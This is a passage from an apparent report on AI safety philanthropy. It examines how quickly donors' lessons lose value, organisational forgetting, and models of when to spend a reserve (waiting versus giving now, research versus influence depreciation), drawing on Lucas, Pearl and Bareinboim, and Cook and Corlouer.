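| Short posts may be the greater propaganda risk | OpenAI, March 2022 | Campaigns used short comments, but also elaborate websites | Partly held |
| Benchmarks often miss real risks | OpenAI, March 2022 | Models also began to outgrow benchmarks quickly | Held |
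| Single neurons are the wrong thing to study | Anthropic, October 2023 | New methods made many neurons look understandable | In dispute |
| Current models don't raise the risk of a biological attack | RAND, by March 2024 | Models became much more capable | Failed |
| Growth in computing spending may soon flatten out | Lohn, by March 2024 | Spending kept growing | Failed |
| Computing spending will keep rising steeply | Epoch AI, by March 2024 | Spending kept growing | Held |
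| **Actors** | | | |
| The leading AI companies are in the US | Muehlhauser, April 2023 | Chinese companies came closer | Held |
| Money for catastrophic risks is much scarcer than expected | Berger, March 2024 | New donors arrived, but gaps remain | Partly held |
| Funders have too few grantmakers | Berger, March 2024 | Grants grew, and staff time stayed scarce | Held |
| Early grants prepared people to help later | Berger, March 2024 | Companies called on groups that donors had funded early | Held |
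| Waiting for more information can be a costly mistake | Berger, March 2024 | The same delay occurred in technical AI safety | Held |
| **Policy** | | | |
| Governments could require audits and incident reports | Muehlhauser, April 2023 | US states passed laws requiring them | Held |
| The US can act first and persuade others to follow | Muehlhauser, April 2023 | The EU gained binding powers first | Failed |
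| AI policy has become much more tractable | Berger, March 2024 | Progress reversed within a year, then partly resumed | Partly held |

Of the 15 lessons, eight held, three failed and four fall in between. In December 2026 the lessons were about 3.3 years old on average. If every lesson has the same constant chance of failing, three failures out of 15 imply a half-life of about 10 years. Counting the four doubtful lessons as failures reduces the half-life to less than four years. A three-year-old lesson has an 82% chance of still holding with the longer half-life and a 57% chance with the shorter one. In the example of the two programmes, such a lesson would be worth 0.41 or 0.29 units of good per dollar, respectively.

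The actual uncertainty is much larger. Even if the 15 lessons were independent and randomly sampled, three failures would be compatible with a half-life anywhere from about 3.5 years to more than 50. The sample is not random, because it includes only lessons that people chose to publish. Eleven of the 15 also come from Open Philanthropy or groups it funded.

The failures had shared causes. AI progressed faster than many people expected, which undermined Lohn's forecast and RAND's reassuring finding and changed the returns to technical research. The American political turn of 2024 and 2025 damaged two of the policy lessons. The sample is therefore closer to two large shocks than to a series of separate failures, and two shocks are little evidence of how often to expect another.

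Checking a lesson only once can also miss a period when it failed. Berger's lesson about policy looked simply wrong in early 2025 but was partly right again by the end of 2026. That later change would not have helped a donor who needed the lesson in between.

It is unclear whether some lessons have held. Open Philanthropy's grantees disagreed about whether the US was right to restrict exports of advanced chips, and judging that from later events requires some idea of what would have happened without the restrictions. The count excludes lessons like these, although they may matter more to a donor than many it includes.

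The count also gives every lesson equal weight. The lesson that misuse takes unexpected forms has held for almost five years, but it does little to help a donor choose between two grants. The lesson about technical research has held up less well, and when Open Philanthropy changed its mind, its technical safety giving rose by $111 million in one year.

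## What kinds of knowledge outlast a change

Some lessons stayed valid after 2022 despite the same upheavals that invalidated others. If donors could tell in advance which lessons would last, they could hold money in reserve and rely on those lessons. This is the best reply to the worry that lessons will go out of date, and it has some support. Economists and computer scientists have worked out when findings carry over to new conditions, and skills and relationships may outlast any single finding.

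### Knowing why people behave as they do

Economists ran into this problem when they used statistical models to advise governments. The models described how households and firms had behaved in the past, and economists assumed that the same relationships would hold under a new policy. In 1976, Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that they often wouldn't, because people act partly on what they expect, and a new policy changes what they have reason to expect. Economists call this argument the *Lucas critique*.

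One of his examples is a tax credit that pays part of the price of new machinery. The economists Hall and Jorgenson had estimated its effect on investment by assuming that firms would treat any change in the credit as permanent. But governments often use such credits to persuade firms to invest sooner, which works best if firms expect the credit to end.

Suppose a machine costs $100 and, using Lucas's rates, loses 15% of its value each year while the firm pays 14% a year to finance it. Owning the machine for a year then costs $114 minus the $85 it is still worth, or $29. A permanent 10% credit reduces both the price and the later value by a tenth, so the yearly cost falls by $2.90, to $26.10.

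Now suppose the credit lasts one year at a time and returns after five years on average. A firm that buys while the credit is available pays $90 for a machine that will still be worth $85 next year, because new machines will be back at full price. Its yearly cost is $17.60. When there is no credit, the cost is $30.70, since the credit might return and reduce the machine's value. Introducing the credit therefore cuts the cost by $13.10, about 4.5 times as much as before. Lucas got the same ratio, though he thought delays in investment would make it somewhat smaller in practice.

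A forecaster who knew only how firms had responded to permanent credits would badly underestimate the effect of a temporary one. But firms compare costs and future values the same way under both policies, so a forecaster who understood that comparison could redo the calculation for the temporary credit.

A donor could use the same reasoning. Suppose AI companies have been giving outside evaluators more access whenever journalists criticise them. This pattern may weaken once Illinois requires independent audits in 2028, because companies will have to allow some of that access anyway. A donor who knew that the companies had given access to protect their reputations could predict that criticism would still work on matters the law doesn't cover.

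Lucas thought economists could predict how people would respond to a new policy only if those people understood it. If a government makes a series of decisions with no announced pattern, people adjust gradually and economists can't predict how. American AI policy since 2023 has looked more like a series of such decisions than a stable rule.

Forecasters had partly got around the problem by giving old data less weight, much as the Kalman filter does. Lucas accepted that this produced good short-term forecasts, but said it was no use for comparing policies over the long run. He also acknowledged that some drift, such as that caused by technological change, has nothing to do with people's expectations. That limits how much his argument can help a donor in AI safety, where much of the change is technological. Keynesian economists questioned whether his critique explained the rise in inflation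 and unemployment in the 1970s.

### Working out which findings carry over

*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) presents a general method for applying an experiment's results in a different setting. The researcher draws a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, then marks each variable whose causes may work differently in the new setting. Leaving a variable unmarked means assuming that nothing relevant about it has changed. Where the marks fall determines whether the old result can be used unchanged, used after an adjustment, or not used at all.

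The simplest adjustment is to reweight the results for different groups of people, as Hotz, Imbens and Mortimer did for job training:

P′(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ P(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) × P′(*z*).

Here P is a probability in the original setting and P′ is one in the new setting. The outcome is *y*, and do(*x*) means the researcher gives everyone the treatment *x*, as in an experiment. The sum runs over the groups *z* and weights each group's old result by its share of the new population.

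Suppose a fellowship trains people in AI safety research. In 2024 it gives out places at random among its applicants, 75% of whom are students and 25% experienced professionals. Two years later, the organisers check which applicants work in the field. By 2027 the shares of students and professionals have reversed, but the results within each group are the same.

| Working in AI safety two years later | Students | Professionals | All applicants, 2024 | All applicants, 2027 |
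|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the fellowship | 50% | 70% | 55% | 65% |
| Without it | 20% | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| Effect, in percentage points | 30 | 10 | 25 | 15 |

If each place costs $20,000, the cost of one extra researcher rises from $80,000 to about $133,000. A donor who could get an extra researcher elsewhere for $100,000 should have funded the fellowship in 2024 but not in 2027. Yet the share of fellows who go on to work in the field has risen from 55% to 65%, so a donor who looked only at the fellows' careers would think the programme had improved.

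Some changes don't require any adjustment. If more of the applicants who are offered places accept them, for example, the effect of taking part stays the same, because the 2024 trial assigned places at random. (This assumes that fellows don't compete with each other for the same few jobs.)

Other changes are harder to interpret. Suppose the organisers recorded only whether applicants passed a coding test, not their experience. In 2024, all the professionals passed and all the students failed. In 2027, 75% of applicants pass. If more professionals are applying, reweighting by test results correctly gives an effect of 15 points. But if the mix of applicants is unchanged and many students now pass with help from AI, the true effect is still 25 points, and reweighting wrongly gives 15. The test results are the same in both cases, so the donor needs to know why they changed. Pearl and Bareinboim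 make the same point with an example in which language skills stand in for age in Los Angeles and New York.

The method can also let a donor make a forecast before the final outcome is known. Pearl and Bareinboim consider a treatment that affects heart disease partly through cholesterol. If the treatment's effect on cholesterol changes, but cholesterol still affects the disease as before, researchers can combine the old trial with new cholesterol measurements. In the fellowship, the intermediate step might be finishing a research paper. Suppose 60% of the 2024 fellows finished one, and 75% of those who did later worked in the field, compared with 25% of those who didn't, which gives the overall 55%. If 90% of a similar group finish papers in 2027, the forecast rises to 70%, and the donor has it two years early.

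But that forecast fails if employers stop being impressed by papers once AI makes them easy to write. It also fails if talent made fellows more likely both to finish a paper and to get a job, because the new finishers would then be less talented on average.

Sometimes the old result no longer applies. If AI agents take over most junior research work, the fellowship may no longer help either students or professionals find jobs. Reweighting the 2024 results would not reveal this, so the donor would have to measure the effect again. If every variable may have changed, the old experiment provides no information about the current effect.

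Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that researchers must already know, at least roughly, where two settings may differ. Munger's argument about conditions with no past cases still applies, since nobody can mark a change on the diagram if they haven't thought of it. But donors who have waited can draw the diagram when they are ready to spend, and by then many of the changes will be visible. They need foresight mainly to decide earlier whether waiting will be worthwhile.

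### What general lessons leave out

Knowledge that applies under many conditions often gives little guidance about any one of them. Lucas himself warned against the "common illusion" that general models are more useful than specific ones tested against evidence. Companies will probably still protect their reputations in 2040, but a donor will have to find out which company cares about which criticism, and which grantee can make use of it.

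A lesson's value depends on how much it improves the donor's choice as well as how long it lasts. Suppose a specific lesson adds 0.5 units of good per dollar while it holds and has a half-life of two years, whereas a general one adds only 0.1 units but has a half-life of twenty years. The specific lesson is worth more, on average, until both are about five years old. After three years it is worth 0.18 units, compared with 0.09 for the general lesson, but after ten years it is worth 0.02, compared with 0.07.

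A donor who expects to spend within a few years should therefore pay for specific findings, even though they won't last. Durable lessons are more useful for a reserve that will stay invested for a decade, but they provide only a small part of the value that a fresh, specific lesson would have had.

### How fast organisations forget

Donors can write down what they know about causes, but much of what makes a good grantmaker is harder to record. With practice, grantmakers get better at judging people and running a grant process, and grantees come to trust them enough to admit when a project is failing. These skills and relationships may remain useful when AI methods or governments change, but an organisation can lose them if its staff leave or stop practising.

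Economists have measured this kind of loss, which they call *organisational forgetting*, mainly in industry. They usually treat a firm's experience as a stock:

experience now = *k* × experience last period + work done this period,

where *k* is the share that the firm keeps. If *k* is below 1, a firm that stops working gradually loses its experience.

The best-known case is the Liberty ship, a cargo ship that American yards built in large numbers during the Second World War. In *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, kingcnut quotes César Hidalgo's summary of the estimates. Argote, Beckman and Epple put the loss of knowledge at 15% to 25% a month in 1990, and Peter Thompson later lowered the estimate to between 3% and 6% by accounting for other factors. But in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, which uses records from the US National Archives, Thompson (2007) found much lower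 rates than earlier researchers had reported and said the true rate might be zero.

It isn't even clear how much the shipbuilders had learned. Output per worker rose sharply at Calship, one of the largest yards, but *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1997) linked the rise to more equipment per worker and to lower quality, which meant a greater risk of dangerous fractures in the ships. If some of the apparent gain in skill came from equipment or corner-cutting, estimates of how fast the skill faded are hard to interpret.

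A similar dispute concerns aircraft. Benkard's influential 2000 study used forgetting to explain why Lockheed's production costs sometimes rose. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes a challenge from Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski, two of whom had worked as economists at McDonnell Douglas. They examined costs at both companies around the time of strikes, when supervisors took over work on the production line. Costs rose slightly and soon returned to normal. Parts shortages and other disruptions explained much of what had looked like forgetting, which played a far smaller role. For a funder, this suggests that a short pause may do little harm if experienced managers keep working.

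The ambulance companies in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet, 2011) seem to have forgotten much faster. The paper studies about 140,000 calls to injured people in Mississippi between 2001 and 2005, and measures performance by how long crews took to get patients to hospital. On average, a company kept about 70% of its experience from one quarter to the next, so only about 25% remained after a year.

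David and Brachet tracked individual paramedics, so they could also separate fading skill from staff turnover. Each quarter, companies kept 77% of current staff's experience but only 37% of former staff's. At those rates, a company would still have 35% of a current employee's earlier experience after a year, but only 2% of a former employee's. Turnover accounted for about 62% of the forgetting when someone with no experience replaced an average paramedic.

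| Evidence | Loss of experience | Left after one year | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships, 1990 estimate | 15–25% a month | 3–14% | 2–4 months |
| Liberty ships, Thompson's estimate as Hidalgo reports it | 3–6% a month | 48–69% | 11–23 months |
| Liberty ships, Thompson's lowest estimate | Possibly none | Possibly all | None |
| Ambulance companies (David and Brachet) | 30% a quarter | 24% | 6 months |
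| Paramedics who stayed (David and Brachet) | 23% a quarter | 35% | 8 months |

These rates describe lost experience, not lost performance. Paramedics with 50% more experience were only about 40 seconds faster on calls that averaged 36 minutes. David and Brachet also cite research showing that people forget fixed sequences of steps especially quickly. Running a grant process is a little like following a fixed sequence, but judging applicants isn't, so skill at judging them may last longer. None of these studies measured trust.

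Keeping experienced staff may matter less in a field that changes quickly. David and Brachet point out that losing an experienced worker harms a firm less when new technology has made their knowledge obsolete. Long experience can also mislead a funder, as when Open Philanthropy's disappointing early grants made it slow to fund technical research again. A funder should probably try hardest to keep the people whose judgement and relationships don't depend on one generation of AI systems.

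### Whether a donor can get lasting knowledge by waiting

Donors who simply wait do gain some durable knowledge, such as published research on how companies respond to regulation. But grantmakers acquire much of their skill by making grants. A donor who makes none for ten years won't build up that skill, and one who starts with skilled staff may lose it. Even at 3% a month, the slowest measurable rate of loss in the table, less than 3% of the original experience would remain after a decade.

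This is a reason to spend some of a reserve early. Suppose a donor has $100 million, which will double before the main round of grants, and must again choose between programmes worth 2 units and 1 unit of good per dollar. Without practice, the donor picks the better programme 60% of the time, so spending all $200 million at the end produces 320 million units on average. Now suppose spending $10 million on practice grants raises that rate to 80%. The practice grants produce 16 million units, and the remaining $90 million doubles to $180 million and produces 324 million, a total of 340 million. Practice is worthwhile here if it raises the success rate to at least 69%.

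A donor who knew the date of the main round, though, could wait and start practising shortly beforehand, because organisations that forget quickly also rebuild their experience quickly. At the ambulance companies' rate, a firm starting from nothing would reach 76% of its long-run level of experience within a year. But in AI safety the date is hard to know, and a donor who may have to respond suddenly to a new law or a dangerous model needs a team already in practice.

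Grantmakers also take longer to learn from their work than paramedics do. The average paramedic in Mississippi had handled 18 of these calls in the previous three months, and each took well under an hour. A grantmaker might approve as many grants but wait years to learn which worked, as with the fellowship above. In a year of practice, new staff would learn how to run the process, but not whether they were choosing good projects.

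Small programmes can probably provide much of the benefit. Clement quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow, who wrote in 1962 that repeating essentially the same task brings "sharply diminishing returns". A donor would then learn much less from the hundredth similar grant than from the tenth, so they could gain a good deal of skill while keeping most of the reserve invested.

A donor could also hire experienced grantmakers later, or give the money to a funder that already has them. But grantmakers only gain experience if somebody makes grants in the meantime, and Coefficient Giving was still short of grantmakers in 2026. If most donors who care about AI safety wait, there may be very few people who know how to spend their money well.

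## How ageing lessons change the best time to spend

A donor who holds a reserve eventually has to choose a year to spend it. Each year of waiting brings new lessons, but it also makes old ones less valuable and has other drawbacks. The work the money pays for can go out of date too, which sometimes makes it better to wait.

### A model of one donor's wait

Suppose that a donor will spend a whole reserve at once, *T* years from now. Giving today does 1 unit of good per dollar. Each year's new lessons add *a* to that, while older lessons lose value at a depreciation rate of *d*. By year *T*, learning has added

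*L*(*T*) = (*a*/*d*)(1 − *e*^(−*dT*)),

or simply *aT* if lessons never age. Waiting also costs a share *c* of the good each year, after subtracting investment returns. This covers rising prices for good projects, the risk that the donor's values drift, and the chance that AI transforms the world first. Compared with 1 for giving now, the good done by waiting is

*V*(*T*) = (1 + *L*(*T*)) × *e*^(−*cT*).

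The table sets *a* to 0.10, in line with Dickens's tentative guess about young causes, and *c* to 0.05.

| Half-life of a lesson | Most that lessons can ever add | Best wait | Gain from the best wait | Result of waiting ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons never age | No limit | 10 years | 21% | 21% more good |
| 10 years | 144% | 5.0 years | 11% | 4% more |
| 5.5 years | 79% | 3.5 years | 8% | 5% less |
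| 2.8 years | 40% | 2.2 years | 5% | 17% less |
| 1 year | 14% | 0.9 years | 2% | 31% less |

The 10-year half-life is the optimistic estimate from the 15 AI safety lessons, and the 5.5-year half-life is the figure for medical reviews. The 2.8-year half-life comes from Cook and Corlouer's guess about how fast influence over AI developers fades.

With a half-life of 2.8 years, the donor's lessons add 0.167 units after 2.2 years. Another year would bring 0.10 units of new learning, but the old lessons would lose a quarter of their value, or 0.042. The difference, 0.058, is exactly what another year of delay costs (5% of 1.167), so the donor should stop waiting. In general, the best wait is

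*T* = (1/*d*) × ln[*a*(*c* + *d*)/(*c*(*a* + *d*))].

Waiting is worthwhile only if *a* is greater than *c*. The depreciation rate doesn't affect this condition, because on the first day the donor has no lessons to age. Ageing does affect how long the donor should wait and how much they gain by waiting. At a half-life of one year, the gain is so small that a slight misjudgement would remove most of it. For example, if *c* is really 0.07, the best possible gain is 0.6%.

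Donors lose more by overestimating how long lessons last than by underestimating it. A donor who believes lessons never age will wait ten years. If lessons actually have a half-life of 2.8 years, that donor does 17% less good than by giving at once, while the best wait would have done 5% more. A donor who makes the opposite mistake, waiting only 2.2 years when lessons never age, still does 9% more good than by giving at once, compared with 21% more for the best wait.

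### Where the two main numbers might come from

Nobody has measured *a* or *c* for AI safety. How much is lost by waiting depends heavily on when AI will transform the world. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of this happening within five years at about 1 in 5, an average of 4.5% a year. He contrasts his view with that of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top human experts at nearly everything is 2030, four years after Ord was writing, which implies an average of about 17% a year.

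If money is useless after that point and investments return 7% a year, a donor who agrees with Kokotajlo has a *c* of about 0.10 before counting any other losses from waiting. Learning at 10% a year would then give them no reason to wait. For a donor who agrees with Ord, investment returns more than offset the risk of being too late, and *c* reaches 0.05 only if other losses from waiting add 7.5% a year. So forecasts about AI can affect the decision more than anything about the lessons themselves.

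*Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* urges people with shares in AI companies to sell most of what they plan to donate and give the money away immediately. A comment on it provides a rough figure for *a*. Using admittedly fake numbers, the commenter valued $1 for a favourite project today as much as $1.70 for the same project in a year. Because the commenter might prefer another project by then, $1.40 with no restrictions in a year would be just as good as the $1.70. On these numbers, a year's learning is worth about 20%, twice the rate in the table. The commenter would still wait only if investments returned more than 40% in a year.

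### When a changing field also teaches faster

The table varies how fast lessons age but keeps the speed of learning fixed. In practice, both speeds may rise together, because new AI systems make old findings obsolete but can also make new research possible, as Open Philanthropy found.

Suppose lessons have a half-life of one year, but the donor learns three times as fast, so *a* is 0.30. The gain from waiting returns to 20%, almost as much as when lessons never age. But the best wait is only 2.2 years instead of ten, because the donor quickly gets close to the ceiling. By then, lessons add 34% to the donor's effectiveness, and can never add more than 43%.

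A donor who learns at the original rate and whose lessons have a half-life of 2.8 years has nearly the same ceiling, 40%, and the best wait is also 2.2 years, but the gain is only 5%. The faster learner does better by getting most of the available learning before the losses from delay build up. Tripling both speeds again would raise the gain to 32% and cut the best wait to about 1.2 years. Rapid change can therefore benefit a donor who waits, but it doesn't support a long wait.

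Learning also slows if every donor waits for others to pay for it. If *a* fell from 0.10 to 0.05 because most donors waited, it would no longer exceed *c*, and no donor would gain from waiting.

The comments on *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* also contain a small example of learning by waiting. A donor had put money into a donor-advised fund, which in practice can pay out only to registered charities. A year later, the donor thought the best opportunities were not registered charities and wished the money were elsewhere. The donor took this as a reason to keep options open. Someone replied that a donor who had tried to make a real grant that year, instead of postponing the choice, might have found the better opportunities in time.

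### Funded work ages too

The research and influence that a donor's money buys can also lose value, although this report has so far treated the good a dollar does as fixed once it is spent. Cook and Corlouer estimated that research depreciates at 3% a year, a half-life of 23 years, and influence at 25% a year, a half-life of 2.8 years.

In the simplest case, the donor knows that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive in exactly ten years, and all that matters is how useful the funded work is then. Research funded today keeps 74% of its value until then, and influence bought today keeps only 8%. If the donor waits two years, the work has two fewer years to age, so when work depreciates at rate *g*, the yearly loss from waiting falls from *c* to *c* − *g*.

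For research, the cost of waiting falls from 0.05 to 0.02. If lessons have a half-life of 2.8 years, the best wait rises from 2.2 to 5.4 years, and the gain from waiting rises from 5% to 16%. For influence, the cost becomes −0.20, so each year of waiting is a benefit. The donor should hold the money until almost the last moment, when a dollar would do about ten times as much good as it would today.

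Most of this advantage depends on knowing the date. Suppose instead that AGI has the same 10% chance of arriving every year, and donors can't tell when it is close. On average, influence will have kept 29% of its value when AGI arrives, and research 77%. These averages are the same whether the donor spends this year or in five years' time, because the expected delay between spending and arrival is always the same.

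So a donor with no idea of the date has a reason to prefer work that lasts, but no extra reason to wait. Real forecasts lie between these two cases. Kokotajlo's peaks in 2028 but has a long tail, with a 10% chance that the date is more than 25 years away.

Some work is also useful before AGI arrives. If an audit programme prevents an accident in 2028, that benefit remains after the programme becomes outdated, and a donor who waited until 2030 would have been too late to help prevent the accident.

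### Cook and Corlouer's model

Cook and Corlouer built a much fuller model of the decision. A single funder controls all the money for reducing AI risk, about $4 billion in 2022, and divides each year's spending between research and influence. Leaving out the effect of the stock on its own price where they assumed there was none, the two stocks change each year as follows:

change in research = (research spending)^0.3 − 0.03 × research

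change in influence = (influence spending)^0.2 × influence^0.3 × competition − 0.25 × influence.

The small exponents mean steep diminishing returns. Doubling a year's spending on research produces only 23% more research, and doubling spending on influence produces only 15% more influence. The competition term raises the price of influence as other groups try to sway AI developers. The model uses guesses that by 2022 a dollar bought 60% as much influence as in 2015, and that it would eventually buy 2% as much.

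Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. The chance that AGI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, so extra work matters most in the middle of the curve. The funder chooses how much to spend each year to maximize that chance, given a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

Each cell gives the best average share of the money to spend per year from 2022 to 2030, followed by the improvement over spending 4% every year. Difficulty is the chance that AGI would have gone well if it had arrived in 2022.

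| Difficulty | AGI expected around 2030 | Around 2040 | Around 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (25% chance) | 25% a year, 38% better | 18% a year, 18% better | 15% a year, 12% better |
| Medium (10% chance) | 30% a year, 39% better | 12% a year, 15% better | 10% a year, 12% better |
| Hard (4% chance) | 35% a year, 12% better | 8% a year, 6% better | 5% a year, 2% better |

They estimated that funders were spending at most 3% a year, which is slower than the rate in every cell. The rates are averages taken from simulated spending schedules, and the improvements depend on the same guesses as the rates.

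Diminishing returns explain much of why so much early spending is best even when influence loses a quarter of its value each year. If a funder has $10 million to spend on influence over ten years, spending $1 million a year leaves 2.6 times as much influence at the end as spending it all in the tenth year, even though most of the influence bought early has faded by then. This comparison ignores interest, competition and the effect of existing influence.

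This is a reason for the field as a whole to spread out its spending. A small donor doesn't have the same problem, because their grants barely change total spending. They can give in the years when everyone else spends least, if they can predict which years those will be.

Dickens's earlier essay, *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, shows how much such assumptions matter. In its model, research never ages, and funders can turn any amount of money into research instantly. They decide once a decade how much to spend, and money left over after AGI still has value. With AGI expected around 2050, the best spending rate peaks at about 3% a year. With AGI expected within ten years, the best rate is 5%, far below the 25% to 35% that Cook and Corlouer found for short timelines. Dickens called it a toy model and trusted only the general conclusion that shorter timelines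 justify faster spending.

Later in 2022, Cook drew nearly all the inputs at random from plausible ranges to find a spending policy that would do reasonably well in many different cases. The best fixed rate was 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best policy was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These results come from few samples, but they are probably a better guide for an uncertain funder than the 35% that was best in a single scenario.

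Cook and Corlouer's model doesn't include learning about interventions, so in the model a funder in 2035 chooses no better between two research projects than one in 2022. Including this learning would favour somewhat later spending, but if lessons age quickly, the shift should be closer to two years than to ten.

*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) studies another kind of learning, in which the funder learns when AGI is likely to arrive. When the funder went from near certainty that it would arrive around 2039 to near certainty that it would arrive around 2027, changing the spending to match improved the result by 40%. The opposite change improved it by 20%. Changing the probability of the early date by less than 10 percentage points made almost no difference, so a donor who is waiting to refine a forecast slightly will gain little.

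### The value of a warning

A warning shortly before AGI would solve the problem of not knowing the date. In the example with a 10% yearly chance of AGI, influence bought in an arbitrary year keeps an average of 29% of its value, while influence bought at the start of a reliable six-month warning keeps 88%.

Cook and Corlouer call such a warning a fire alarm. If funders could spend 10% of their remaining money during a six-month alarm, the result was 36% better than with no alarm. If they could spend 20% during a year-long alarm, it was 56% better. Surprisingly, an alarm also made it better to spend faster beforehand. The spending rates in the table above assume no alarm.

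These gains are hard to interpret because they depend partly on the model's units for money. Cook expected last-minute research to be difficult to buy, and so cut the exponent on research spending from 0.3 to 0.05 during an alarm. With this change, spending $400 million a year is 22% as productive during the alarm as before it if the model counts money in millions, but only 4% as productive if it counts in thousands. The direction of the result is plausible, but a funder shouldn't plan around the figure of 36% or 56%.

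There are also practical reasons for doubt. Cook mentioned that money may be tied up in investments, people may panic, and companies close to AGI may stop listening to outsiders. A donor may also fail to recognise the alarm. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord expects the uncertainty to last until events are already under way, when only blunt responses will be possible.

### How far to trust the depreciation rates

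The rates of 3% and 25% are guesses that Cook made alone in October 2022, after spending "at least five minutes" on each input and sometimes no more. The 90% intervals for the half-life run from 3.5 to 69 years for research and from under three months to 4.6 years for influence.

The published reasoning also contains slips. To estimate how fast research loses value, Cook asked how much work on large language models would still be useful if AGI didn't arrive until 2050, and guessed 1% to 30%. The calculation uses 38 years for the 28 years from 2022 to 2050, and gives a loss of 12% a year for both ends of the range. Even over 38 years, the loss would be only 3% a year if 30% of the work stayed useful.

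With the correct 28 years, the range is 4% to 16% a year, which means a half-life of 4 to 16 years. Cook's 3% is below this range and would leave 43% of the research still useful in 2050. A lower rate may be right for safety research as a whole, since not all of it concerned language models. But for research on language models, Cook's own guess implies much faster ageing than the 3% used in the model.

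The published equation for influence also has a sign problem. It subtracts the depreciation term, but the rate Cook gives is already negative, so influence would grow by 25% a year if the equation were taken literally. Cook clearly means a loss, and the software may use the correct sign.

Some of the model's inputs went out of date within weeks of publication, when FTX collapsed. The estimate of available money started from $32.3 billion across effective altruism, of which $17 billion belonged to FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. Cook and Corlouer had also assumed that the movement's money was growing by 20% a year, but without Bankman-Fried's fortune it had grown by only about 6% a year since 2015. In their model, slower growth lowers the best spending rate, though that rate stays above what funders were spending at the time.

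There don't seem to be any newer numerical estimates of the two rates. If influence fades by 25% a year, 36% of the influence that safety funders had in October 2022 would remain in December 2026. Influence in Washington faded faster than that when Trump revoked Biden's executive order. But outside evaluators have gained access to the leading companies, so influence over companies has probably faded more slowly than Cook guessed.

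Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, expects safety advocates to have less influence in the later scenarios, because other groups will be competing for attention, a government may be running the leading project, and China may be ahead. But advocates will also understand the problem better by then, and will have had more time to turn money into working organisations.

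Forethought concludes that people who can work directly on preventing an AI takeover should concentrate on the earlier scenarios, and that funders should concentrate on those around 2035. This is a judgement about which futures to prepare for. It doesn't mean funders should wait until 2035 to spend, because some of what would help then, such as new organisations, has to start years earlier.

### Early work and a distant target

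Work can also lose value because the funder aimed it at the wrong problem. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord calls this *nearsightedness*. Someone might spend ten years making one kind of AI safer and then discover that a different part of AI was more dangerous, that regulation mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Even if the work was good, they could have achieved more by starting later, when the danger was clearer.

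At the time, a survey of 174 experts gave a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI, and the leading researchers among them said 2050. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 would be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. He expected 25 to 35 years to pass before most of the risk, and a tenfold difference over that period is 7% to 9% a year. This is close to the 10% that Dickens suggested for learning, although Ord's figure also covers better tools and work that others would have done.

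Those sources overlap, so a donor has to avoid counting the same loss twice. If a new method replaces the one that a research project studied, a donor can treat this as something they would have learned by waiting, which raises *a*, or as ageing of the work they funded, which raises *g*. Adding it to both would make waiting look better than it is.

Other early work gains value with time. Ord lists setting the right course for a field, improving one's own skills or organisation, and attracting more people and money. An hour spent building a movement early on might lead to a hundred hours of work later. He thought it plausible that this kind of work was worth ten times as much in 2014 as it would be later. The best kinds of early spending could therefore be worth about a hundred times as much as the worst, a far bigger difference than any gain from choosing the right year in the first table.

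The growth of the MATS training programme fits this argument, and Open Philanthropy's disappointing early technical grants fit the argument about nearsightedness. But both arguments have exceptions. Ord accepted that some early research is necessary to show that a risk is real or to attract other scientists, and that some research has to proceed in stages that can't be skipped by spending more later. He also warned that a movement that grows too fast may change its values or collapse.

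Much of the delay Ord recommended is now over. In *Broad Timelines*, he gives a median date of 2038 for transformative AI, 12 years after he wrote. At a discount of 7% to 9% a year, specific research done now would be worth roughly a third to just under half of the same research done in 2038, compared with a tenth in 2014. He also thinks AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which makes direct work more valuable today. In an August 2026 interview with Wiblin, he agreed that preparing for an early arrival also has the advantage of being more concrete.

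Ord doesn't think this rules out slow projects. He gives a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives before a five-year project pays off, so the project keeps about 80% of its expected value. Someone's best option is often several times better than their second best, so a 20% loss often won't change which option is best. He is more doubtful about projects that depend on the details of today's world, such as who is running the US government or which companies lead.

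### Which effect wins

The table combines these effects for a donor whose lessons have a half-life of 2.8 years, with *a* at 0.10 and *c* at 0.05. The growth rate for the training programme is illustrative.

| What the money buys | AGI known to be ten years away | Date unknown, with no warning |
|---|---|---|
| Influence that loses 25% a year | Wait until near the end | Wait about 2.2 years |
| Research that loses 3% a year | Wait about 5.4 years | Wait about 2.2 years |
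| A training programme that grows 20% a year | Give now | Wait about 2.2 years |

When the donor knows the date, waiting is better if *a* + *g* is greater than *c*. For the training programme, *g* is −0.20 because a year's delay means losing a year of growth, and learning at 10% a year can't make up for that. When every year is equally likely, *g* no longer matters and the donor only has to compare *a* with *c*, assuming a programme founded later could grow just as fast. A donor who doesn't know the date will also tend to have a higher *c*, since AGI may arrive before they spend. If *c* is above 0.10, they shouldn't wait at all.

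When lessons age faster, every wait in the table gets shorter except the one for influence. For influence, a donor with a known date should still hold the money even if they learn nothing, because influence fades so quickly. In the Cook and Corlouer model, diminishing returns would limit how much the whole field could usefully save for the end.

Two recent recommendations for large donors differ in much the same way. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* reports that MacAskill suggested in a draft that a large donor might give away about 5% of their current budget before the end of 2029 and keep most of the rest for the *intelligence explosion*, a period when AI systems rapidly improve AI. The reply recommends giving away 30% to 50% instead. Over roughly three years, MacAskill's figure is less than 2% a year, while the reply's is between 10% and 20%.

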